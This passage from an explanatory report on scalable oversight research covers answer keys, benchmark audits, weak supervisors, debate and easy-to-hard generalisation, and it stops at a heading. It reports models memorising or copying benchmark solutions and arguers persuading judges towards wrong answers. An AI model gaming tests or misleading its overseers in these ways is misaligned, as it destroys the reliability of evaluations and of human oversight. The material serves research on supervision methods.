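The second proposal is to use research completed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The experimenter gives the model the information that researchers had at the start and uses what they found as the answer key. Bowkis and colleagues suggest comparing several easier training tasks to see which best prepares a model for such problems. They also suggest giving an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project and judging how well it continues the work by comparison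 with what the human researchers did.

This kind of answer key takes little work to write, but experimenters have to wait for the result. The key also becomes unreliable for newer models with later cutoffs, which may have been trained on the result. Using older models gives experimenters more finished research to choose from, although those models are also weaker.

Published results can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientific fields correct their errors at different rates. Physics is fairly good at it because its hypotheses are easy to test, while psychology is worse. They add that alignment research could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect at any given time, and that nobody may be able to tell which. A single recent alignment paper is therefore a poor answer key for a question about alignment, even if the model has never seen it.

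An experimenter could accept only results that another group has reproduced, and ask what the researchers observed, such as whether accuracy rose, rather than whether they interpreted it correctly. Both precautions make the answer key more reliable, but they also make the question more clear-cut and less like the judgement the test is supposed to represent. Published projects are also a biased sample, because researchers tend to write up the ones that worked. A model that predicted success every time might appear to judge research well, so the test set needs abandoned projects as well. Even then, the outcome shows only whether a project succeeded, not whether another would have been a better use of the time.

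### Answers the model has already seen

An accurate answer key is of little use if the model has already learned the answers, because a method that only prompts the model to repeat them from memory might appear to improve the model's judgement.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems chosen from SWE-bench, and found that all the leading models it tested had memorised at least some of the material. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, looking for signs that they had seen it in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for one problem from a short piece of its description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem and its solution from the identification number alone.

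Keeping the questions private helps, as does writing new ones. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the collection's development and has exclusive access to part of it. If an answer comes from research completed after a model's training cutoff, the model can't have memorised it in training, but it can still look it up during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped a newer set of programming problems, SWE-bench Pro, after some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. An experimenter using recent research as an answer key would have to restrict the model's web access to pages published before the result.

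### How often answer keys are wrong

Three audits in 2026 found far more errors in the question sets than their users had allowed for. The audits' percentages are easy to misquote because they refer to different groups of questions.

| Set | Questions examined | Found faulty | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which a model often failed | 82 (59.4% of the 138) | at least 16.4% |
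| SWE-bench Pro, AI agents with a researcher | 286 of 731 public tasks, which a first check flagged | 200 | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, human engineers | the same 286 | 249 | 34.1% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 128 | 42.7% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 50 | 19 | 38% |

The 59.4 per cent for SWE-bench Verified refers only to the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. OpenAI found that 35.5 per cent of these problems had tests that required unstated details, 18.8 per cent had tests for functionality that was not in the description, and 5.1 per cent had other flaws. The flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the whole set, but the share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. In particular, the audit could have missed tests that are too weak, because these let models pass and the audit left out problems that models usually pass.

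These answer keys had been carefully checked. Three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500, and it took at least six engineers per problem to find what those experts had missed.

OpenAI responded by recommending SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30 per cent, between the two figures in the table. This audit did look for weak tests. The engineers chose them as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the AI agents did so for 4.1 per cent. In the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person separately audited the tasks and judged 15 to 24 per cent of them unsolvable. That range may be lower partly because a task with weak tests is still solvable.

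Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 per cent of FrontierMath problems were faulty. In October 2025, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known but uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of the private problems in Tiers 1–3. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in the version released in June, a total of 42 per cent of the original 350.

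The errors may have distorted earlier conclusions about AI ability. The October article estimated that models could eventually solve at most 70 per cent of the problems. Of the remaining 30 per cent, it allowed 10 for errors, which left 20 that were out of the models' reach. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors alone could account for the whole 30 per cent.

AI models helped find the errors in both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. They make thorough checking practical, but a model that is also under test should not make the final decision on how its own answers are marked. In both audits, people reviewed what the models had flagged, so they were less likely to notice wrong answers that the models had accepted.

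### What a wrong key does to a score

Errors in a key do the least damage when they are random. Suppose that a key to yes/no questions is wrong at rate $e$, and that its errors have nothing to do with the models' answers. The earlier formula for agreement with a supervisor then applies to the key as well, with $s = 1-e$, so a model with true accuracy $a$ will have a measured score of

$$e + (1-2e)a.$$

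Every difference between two models therefore shrinks by the factor $1-2e$. If $e$ is 10 per cent, a supervisor, student and ceiling with true accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 per cent will appear to score 58, 66 and 74. PGR is unaffected, because the factor appears in both halves of the fraction and cancels:

$$\frac{70-60}{80-60} = \frac{66-58}{74-58} = 0.5.$$

However, the result is less certain, because the gaps have shrunk and the sampling error has not. With 1,000 questions and independent errors, the standard error of this ratio rises from about 0.09 to 0.11, and the experimenter would need nearly 1,700 questions to get back to the original precision.

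For questions with four options, the factor is $1-\tfrac{4}{3}e$ if wrong answers are spread evenly. For a FrontierMath answer such as a large integer, two wrong answers will almost never match, so the factor is close to $1-e$. Software tests that reject some correct solutions at random have the same effect, and PGR is again unaffected. But the rejections are no longer random once a model has memorised the details that the tests require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On such problems, a model that has memorised those details scores higher than one that writes correct code from the description.

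Errors that the key shares with the supervisor are far more harmful. Suppose a supervisor gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the key repeats ten of those mistakes. One student answers every question correctly, while another copies those ten mistakes and gets everything else right.

| | Truly correct | Matches the key |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70 | 80 |
| Perfect student | 100 | 90 |
| Student that copies the ten mistakes | 90 | 100 |

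The key ranks the students in the wrong order, and adding more questions of the same kind would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong result. PGR doesn't correct the ranking. If the ceiling model learned the same ten mistakes from its training labels, it also scores 100. The perfect student then has a PGR of $(90-80)/(100-80) = 0.5$, while the student that copied the mistakes has a PGR of 1. The disagreement set also shrinks from 30 questions to 20, because it loses the ten on which the supervisor's error was persuasive enough to get into the key.

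The answer key should come from a source as unlike the supervisor as possible, so that the two share few mistakes. If the supervisor is a programmer who tries a few simple inputs, a key based on a few simple tests will share many of the programmer's mistakes, but a key that records a deliberately planted bug will include it however well it is hidden. If the supervisor is a non-expert who believes what most textbooks say, experts who learned from the same textbooks may believe it too.

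Checking only the questions that a model fails, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, would expose all ten errors if the model were the perfect student, but none if the model had copied them, because all its answers would be marked correct. An audit therefore needs a random sample of the questions on which the model, the supervisor and the key all agree.

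## How is a supervisor made worse than the experimenter?

Once experimenters have an answer key, they need a supervisor who gets some of the questions wrong. They can use a smaller model, recruit people without the relevant expertise, give people too little time, or hide part of the evidence. Each option simulates one reason people might misjudge a capable model's work but leaves out others.

| Supervisor | What it imitates | What it leaves out |
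|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | People who understand less than the model they supervise | Specifically human mistakes, such as trusting a fluent argument |
| Non-experts | People overseeing work in a field they don't know | Questions that experts also get wrong |
| People with little time | Busy reviewers | Work they couldn't judge however long they had |
| People who can't see all the evidence | A model that has read far more than its supervisor | Reasoning that the supervisor couldn't follow even with all the evidence |

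Two supervisors with the same accuracy can also pose very different problems for a training method, depending on which questions they get wrong.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a code reviewer misjudges 30 of every 100 programs, and a model trains on the reviewer's verdicts. Training rewards the model for matching the reviewer, so what the model learns depends on which rule for judging programs best matches those verdicts.

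If the reviewer makes mistakes at random, nothing about a program predicts whether its label is wrong. A rule that is right about a fraction $a$ of programs will then match a fraction $0.3 + 0.4a$ of the labels. This is highest when $a = 1$, so the correct rule fits the labels best, even though it matches only 70 per cent of them. Given enough examples, training on these labels should push the model towards the correct rule.

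Now suppose that the reviewer's only mistake is to approve every program whose only fault is crashing on an empty input, and that 30 of every 100 programs are like this. The correct rule still matches 70 per cent of the labels, but a rule that approves both these programs and working ones matches all the labels, so more labels from the same reviewer would only reinforce the wrong rule.

Real supervisors probably make both systematic and random errors. Suppose a reviewer always approves programs with a particular fault, which 10 of every 100 programs have, and makes another 20 mistakes at random. The rule that best fits the reviewer's judgements approves the 10 faulty programs and is right about the other 90.

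| Errors per 100 programs | Labels that the best-fitting rule matches | Accuracy of that rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 random | 70% | 100% |
| 20 random, 10 systematic | 80% | 90% |
| 30 systematic | 100% | 70% |

The reviewer is 70 per cent accurate in every row. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, a model that learned the best-fitting rule would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1, 0.67 or 0, depending on the row. So readers can't judge how hard a test was from the supervisor's accuracy alone.

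A model doesn't always learn the best-fitting rule. It may be unable to recognise the fault that the reviewer overlooks, or training may end before the model learns the pattern. It may also find the correct rule easier to learn because it already knows a lot about working programs. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited weak labels would learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, but real students train on limited data. In a preliminary experiment with different kinds of artificial errors, they found that students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

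### A smaller model as supervisor

Using a small model as the supervisor is cheap and fast because it needs no human participants. Burns and colleagues established the standard version in 2023 with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label a separate set of questions, and trained a larger model on those labels.

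They tried this on three families of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, all converted to yes/no questions. The second was the chess puzzles. The third was the reward-modelling step of RLHF, which here meant predicting which of several ChatGPT replies a person preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | Most successful addition |
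|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rose | Encouraging confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Recovery fell | Training through intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Recovery stayed poor | Extra practice on ChatGPT conversations |

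The addition that worked best on the language datasets, the confidence loss, changes the label that the student trains on. Let $w$ be the probability that the weak supervisor gives to "true", and let $\hat{s}$ be 1 if the student itself leans towards "true" and 0 otherwise. The student then trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{s},$$

where $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students during the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.3 but the student leans towards "true", the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student can overrule the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. It did so mainly by making the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

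For chess, the researchers had the small model train a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next size up. This helped because recovery in chess was good across small gaps in model size and poor across large ones. The method made little difference on the language datasets and none in reward modelling.

The weak result in reward modelling matters most in practice because developers already depend on that step to train their models. Extra training on the conversations raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, but it reached only 30 to 40 per cent even when the researchers also used correct labels to stop training at the best moment. They list the difference between this task and the language datasets as an open question. The correct labels here are human raters' preferences, so a perfect score would mean predicting the raters' choices, including any bad ones.

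The small models' errors were systematic in that they depended on the question, but the students had trouble copying them. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Students may therefore copy fewer errors from a small model than from an equally accurate person. Burns and colleagues warn that future models trained on human writing may imitate human mistakes much more easily.

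Uzunoğlu and colleagues got much higher recovery in 2026 by discarding labels that were probably wrong. Using questions with known answers, they trained a small network, which they call a trust function, to estimate the probability that an answer is right from the supervisor's internal activity at the end of that answer. They then applied it to different questions and kept the labels with the highest estimates. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler method, keeping the labels about which the supervisor was most confident, but this helped only when the labels were very bad.

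The trust functions worked in all three domains tested: multiple-choice questions about the world, mathematical problems and chess puzzles. The main baseline was training on weak labels chosen without regard to trust. On the multiple-choice questions, the trust functions gave students of eight sizes between 93 and 114 per cent of the improvement over the untrained student that correct labels gave. The baseline gave 12 to 91 per cent. Training on correct labels was significantly better than using the trust functions for two of the eight sizes and significantly worse for one.

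In mathematics, recovery was 89 to 93 per cent, but the baseline had already reached 73 to 85 per cent. The filtered students' accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than the baseline's. One supervisor, which scored 4.3 per cent on the test problems, helped a student improve from 10.9 to 22.0 per cent. (The baseline got the same student to 19.6 per cent and correct labels got it to 22.9.)

In the main multiple-choice evaluation, the supervisor scored 52.6 per cent on the test questions, but 98 per cent of the labels that the trust function kept were correct. The students were therefore trained on very few of the supervisor's mistakes, so high recovery here doesn't mean that they learned to disregard them. The kept labels tend to belong to easier questions, which makes the experiment partly a test of easy-to-hard generalisation.

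The filter was less effective in mathematics, where 31 per cent of the kept labels were wrong in one evaluation. Those errors may still have done little damage, because they act more like random ones. The student was rewarded for giving an answer that matched the label, and it would rarely give the same wrong number as the supervisor.

A trust function also needs labelled questions in a similar format. It became less reliable when the researchers moved it between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. For a fuzzy task on which everyone's judgement is flawed, there may be no reliable labels to train it on. And if the supervisor consistently misses a fault that never appears in the labelled questions, the trust function has no examples to learn from and can't learn to distrust the supervisor's labels in those cases.

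### Non-experts as supervisors

Human supervisors make human mistakes, and they can question the model before deciding. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. In her example, a language model has absorbed a lot of medical research and a lot of nonsense. The experiment tests whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature.

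Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a research programme with three roles. The non-experts understand the task but can't do it reliably, the model has most of the skill needed but doesn't use it reliably, and the experts only judge the result.

In what the researchers call the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to align the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare it with a model aligned under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight procedure and repeat the process. They want a procedure that non-experts can carry out correctly on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check the result when the work is beyond the experts too.

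For their own trial in 2022, Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design in two ways. Participants could only talk to the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and could not retrain it or look inside it. The researchers scored the results against existing answer keys instead of using experts. One set of 100 questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension collection that Wen and colleagues later used. Participants had five minutes per question, while QuALITY's stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

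| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, but still much worse than the experts. They were also overconfident. When the four participants' combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right 81 per cent of the time on MMLU and 88 per cent on QuALITY.

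Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks and excluded one person per task from the results. Working alone, those two people had scored 84 and 89 per cent, well above the model, so with them included the model would no longer have been more capable than all its supervisors. The researchers acknowledge that excluding them made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question, whereas supervisors in real use have to decide for themselves whether a method can be trusted.

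In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly if they had exchanged more than one turn with the model. They suggest a simpler explanation for some of the improvement: participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that a participant knows the answers to a share $k$ of the MMLU questions and guesses among four options on the others. An unaided score of 57.2 per cent then implies

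$$k = \frac{0.572 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.43.$$

If participants accept the model's answers to the remaining 57 per cent, and the model is right about 57.2 per cent of those, they score $0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572$, or about 76 per cent. The actual score was 75.4. The model was probably less accurate on the questions that people didn't know, so the match is partly luck, but participants could have come fairly close to the actual score without judging any of the model's reasoning. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72 per cent, a little below the actual 76.8. The difference may be because participants could ask the model for a quotation and find it in the story, although 100 questions are too few to be sure.

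This kind of improvement should shrink as models get better, because people will know fewer things that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that they expected to be difficult without specialist knowledge, and recruited 192 people to answer them. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. It was a version of GPT-4 that got 75 per cent of the questions right. Half the participants read arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model. The arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

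In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, some with the model's guidance on what to check. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, would produce this result. It leads supervisors to make systematic errors that match the model's. A supervisor who always accepted this model's answer would be right 75 per cent of the time, but training the model on those verdicts would not correct any of its errors. An experiment with human supervisors should therefore include a baseline that always accepts the model's answer.

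Non-experts may also be unable to say what they want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this using detailed requirement documents for real websites as the answer key. They gave a model only a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". Their program breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one, it asks the user to choose or rank options, or to say that they don't know or don't care. It then revises the remaining questions, and at the end it writes a full requirement document. The score is the share of the original requirements that this document satisfies.

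| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline improvement of 54 per cent compares the last two columns for Gemini. Gemini did worse with free conversation than when asking nothing, so the improvement over asking nothing is smaller, at 19 per cent.

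The researchers simulated the non-experts in these main tests by giving another model, DeepSeek-R1, the full list of requirements and telling it to behave like a non-expert. They checked its behaviour against records of real users, but a model acting ignorant may still reveal more than a person who has never thought about, say, how a site should handle refunds. The supervisor's errors are mostly omissions, and they are systematic because a non-expert tends to leave out the same technical requirements every time. These tests don't measure whether a user would notice a mistake in the finished website.

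### Too little time, or too little evidence

A time limit creates a gap between the supervisor and the experimenter that the experimenter can remove by lifting the limit. People can usually answer QuALITY questions when they have enough time to read the story, so experiments with hurried judges simulate a lack of time rather than a lack of understanding.

The judges in Wen and colleagues' reading task were wrong more often than chance after the model had been through one form of training. Random slips made in a hurry wouldn't explain that, so the model's arguments must have been pulling the judges towards wrong answers. Limited time left the judges open to errors, and training the model for approval made those errors systematic.

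Hiding evidence creates a larger gap. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used QuALITY questions, but its judges saw only short quotations from the story, which other people chose to reveal. The stories were science fiction, so general knowledge helped little. In 91 per cent of debates, the judge began by giving each of the two answers a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

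People also played the capable model. Most of the 19 participants, who took turns as judges and debaters, belonged to New York University's debate team. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers, each writing up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge could end the debate after any round and lost a few points for each extra round. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single person who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

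Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies ($p = 0.04$). The researchers estimated that the highest realistic score was about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies and revealed, on average, only 3.5 per cent of the story, so judges weren't simply reading the story piece by piece.

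The judges' errors in consultancy were systematic, in that they leaned towards whatever the consultant argued. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40 per cent of the time. Given the overall accuracy of 74 per cent, judges must have been wrong in only about 12 per cent of the sessions with an honest consultant. In 52 per cent of their mistakes, they had failed to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant. A model trained on these verdicts would learn that withholding evidence is rewarded. Debate reduces this error because the opponent can supply what the dishonest side leaves out. In 46 per cent of the mistakes that remained, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence.

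The gap also depended on how well the arguer could lie. When GPT-4 took over the arguing, judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent). An experimenter who had tested only GPT-4 might have concluded that debate was useless.

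A judge who knows nothing about a story has no stake in the answer, but people often have firm opinions about real questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among judges with sceptical prior beliefs, accuracy rose from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent with debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent with consultancy, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. These judges already held their mistaken beliefs, and people with similar beliefs would probably make similar mistakes. Such mistakes are closer to how a whole profession might misjudge a piece of research than the mistakes judges make because a story is hidden from them.

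### Checking that the gap is usable

Before testing a method, an experimenter should check that the supervisor does better than chance. On yes/no questions, labels that are right half the time contain no information, and if random errors make more than half of them wrong, the opposite of the truth fits them best. If the supervisor will have help, as Michael and colleagues' judges did, the experimenter should measure accuracy with that help. A supervisor with good average accuracy can still fail completely on one type of question. The reviewer who always approves programs that crash on an empty input is right 70 per cent of the time overall but always wrong about those programs.

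A supervisor that is only a little better than chance can change which method looks best. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter student with each of two supervisors. The results below are for BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. The student's ceiling on BoolQ was 89.9 per cent.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, plain training | Student, confidence loss |
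|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss helped with the better supervisor, but with the worse one it left the student less accurate than the supervisor itself. On science questions, it helped with both. Testing only one supervisor on BoolQ would have missed this difference, so it is worth testing several.

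The student also needs room to improve. A very weak supervisor doesn't guarantee this, because a large student may be far ahead of its supervisor before training. The experimenter could train one model on correct labels before testing any methods, to see how far the untrained student is below its ceiling.

The hardest thing to check is whether the supervisor's errors resemble those of the people it stands in for. One way to check is to have real supervisors answer some of the same questions. Suppose a small model and a group of human reviewers each misjudge 300 of 1,000 programs. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong about roughly 90 programs. An overlap of 100 would mean the small model matches the reviewers' accuracy but not their mistakes, while an overlap of 250 would make it a good substitute.

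The experimenter can also check whether the supervisor's errors behave like random ones by training a second student on correct labels, with as many flipped at random as the supervisor got wrong. If the two students are equally accurate, the supervisor's errors were no harder to overcome than random noise, and a method that overcomes them has not been tested on the errors that people share. For a more direct comparison, Burns and colleagues propose having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar.

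## What counts as a hard question, and for whom?

The result of an easy-to-hard experiment depends on how the experimenter sorted the questions into easy ones for training and hard ones for testing.

A question can be hard in several ways. It may be hard for people to answer, which experimenters usually judge from its grade level, an expert's rating or the number of reasoning steps in its solution. It may be hard for models, meaning that many of them get it wrong or give the right answer a low probability (a high "loss"). Or its answer may be hard to check.

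A question can be hard in one sense and easy in another. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of American school science questions. A third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The ball speeds up, but three large models got this wrong. The same models correctly answered an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river.

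### Sorting by human difficulty

In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues published the best-known experiment on questions sorted by hardness, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They used six human measures of hardness: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required (from remembering to evaluating), question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. A seventh measure was the loss of several models with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy generally fell as questions got harder on each measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another.

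The researchers tested models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They showed a model up to ten examples in its prompt, trained a simple classifier on its internal activity, or adjusted a small set of added weights. The last two methods used 160 training questions. The researchers calculated the supervision gap recovered (SGR), the share of the improvement from hard training data that easy data also gives. The table shows their results for Llama 2 70B with examples in the prompt, tested only on hard questions.

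| Questions | Easy | Hard | SGR, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

The main finding was that easy data recovered 70 to 100 per cent of the gap, but only the ARC result is precise. The StrategyQA result is consistent with easy data giving no benefit, and the MMLU result is consistent with it giving less than half the benefit of hard data. The margins of error are wide because each of these sets had only a few hundred hard test questions, and because the percentages are calculated by dividing by the gap, which was sometimes small.

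Hase and colleagues also found that easy data can be the better choice when hard labels are more expensive or less reliable. On MMLU, training on easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions once 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard ones were wrong. These error rates are plausible, since experts disagree about many graduate-level questions. Spending the same budget on easy questions also usually gave better results when hard labels cost twice as much.

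Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained one model to write solutions to mathematics problems and another, the evaluator, to score them. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems that people have sorted into five levels of difficulty. The training data had worked solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5, and the researchers trained the evaluator on the easy levels. For each test problem, they had the first model write many solutions and took a vote among the answers, weighting each vote by the evaluator's score. This beat an unweighted vote, and by more on the hard problems.

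They found a similar benefit in programming. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems fully solved 3.3 per cent of interview-level problems in a single attempt. When an evaluator trained on the same introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts, the share rose to 10.7 per cent.

Using the evaluator's scores as a training reward had much less effect on hard problems. The best 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.8 to 34.0 per cent on the whole mathematics test, narrowly beating an earlier model trained on all five levels, which scored 33.0. Its accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent on easy problems, but only from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent on hard ones. Judging from the published scores, the test had about 260 hard problems, so the model solved roughly three more. A reader who saw only the overall score would probably attribute the improvement to easy-to-hard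 generalisation, although it came almost entirely from easy problems.

### Sorting by how often models fail

Kordi and colleagues sorted questions by how thousands of models had answered them, rather than by human opinion. They collected published results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, for six sets of questions: ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (mostly reasoning puzzles) and MuSR (questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries). Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each set.

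They estimated difficulty with the Rasch model, which educational testers use for school examinations. It gives each test-taker $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$, chosen so that the probability of a correct answer,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}},$$

fits the recorded answers as well as possible. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If every model has answered every question, the Rasch model should rank the questions in essentially the same order as the plain failure rate.

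The researchers divided each set into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time, and compared each model's accuracy on the other nine bins with its accuracy before training.

Training helped most on bins of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but much worse from about the middle of the range upwards. Training on a distant bin sometimes left a model less accurate than before, and this happened in both directions. On BBH, for example, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones. On ARC, training on any bin changed almost nothing. GSM8K was a partial exception, because the Qwen models improved across a moderate range of difficulty, but the Llama models mostly did not.

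Some bins were very small, with about 117 questions each in ARC and 76 in MuSR. The researchers left two other datasets out of their main results because the models learned little from bins of fewer than 55 questions. The results for MuSR, and perhaps ARC, may therefore partly reflect a lack of training data. MMLU-Pro is stronger evidence because it had about 1,200 questions per bin.

Failure rates also make a question with a wrong answer key look extremely hard. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulty from 5,000 models' answers to GSM8K. About 1 per cent of the questions had flawed reference answers, and these questions came out 3.7 points harder than the rest on the Rasch scale. A model with a 90 per cent chance of matching the key on an ordinary question would have about an 18 per cent chance on a flawed one. If the questions were sorted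 by difficulty into ten equal bins and all the flawed ones fell into the hardest, they would make up about a tenth of that bin.

Faulty questions are more common among those that every model fails. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions about images. All 12 models failed the same 695 questions, and human reviewers confirmed that 27.8 per cent of those were faulty. For strong models on an old test, faults may even account for most failures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that the share of faulty questions in GSM8K was larger than the share leading models got wrong. An experimenter who sorts questions by failure rate should therefore have people check the most-failed group first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to choose which questions to check by looking for unusual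 patterns in different models' answers.

### How the sorting changes the test

Suppose an experimenter has six science questions with the following invented figures.

| Question | School grade | Models that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 55% |
| B | 4 | 10% |
| C | 5 | 20% |
| D | 6 | 15% |
| E | 7 | 70% |
| F | 8 | 30% |

Splitting them in half by each measure gives different easy and hard sets.

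| Sorted by | Easy set (average failure rate) | Hard set (average failure rate) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grade | A, B, C (28%) | D, E, F (38%) | 10 points |
| Failure rate | B, C, D (15%) | A, E, F (52%) | 37 points |

Swapping A and D alone makes the difference in failure rate between the two sets nearly four times as large. If the experimenter sorts by grade, the model trains on A, which most models fail, and the hard test includes D, which most models can already answer. The gap in difficulty that the model has to generalise across is therefore smaller than the grades suggest.

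Sorting by failure rate causes a different problem. Suppose the supervisor can reliably label questions only up to fifth-grade level. The easy set now includes D, which the supervisor may label wrongly, and the hard set includes A, which the supervisor could label reliably. The experiment no longer separates questions with reliable labels from questions without them.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures of difficulty are poorly suited to studying language models. That is reasonable when choosing training data to make a model more capable. But the supervision problem exists because people can't label some questions, so an alignment experiment should sort questions by what its supervisor can label. It should also report how often models fail each set, so readers can tell how far the model had to generalise. Asking a model to guess which questions people find hard is a poor shortcut,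 because *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the actual difficulty for people.

### Why the findings differ

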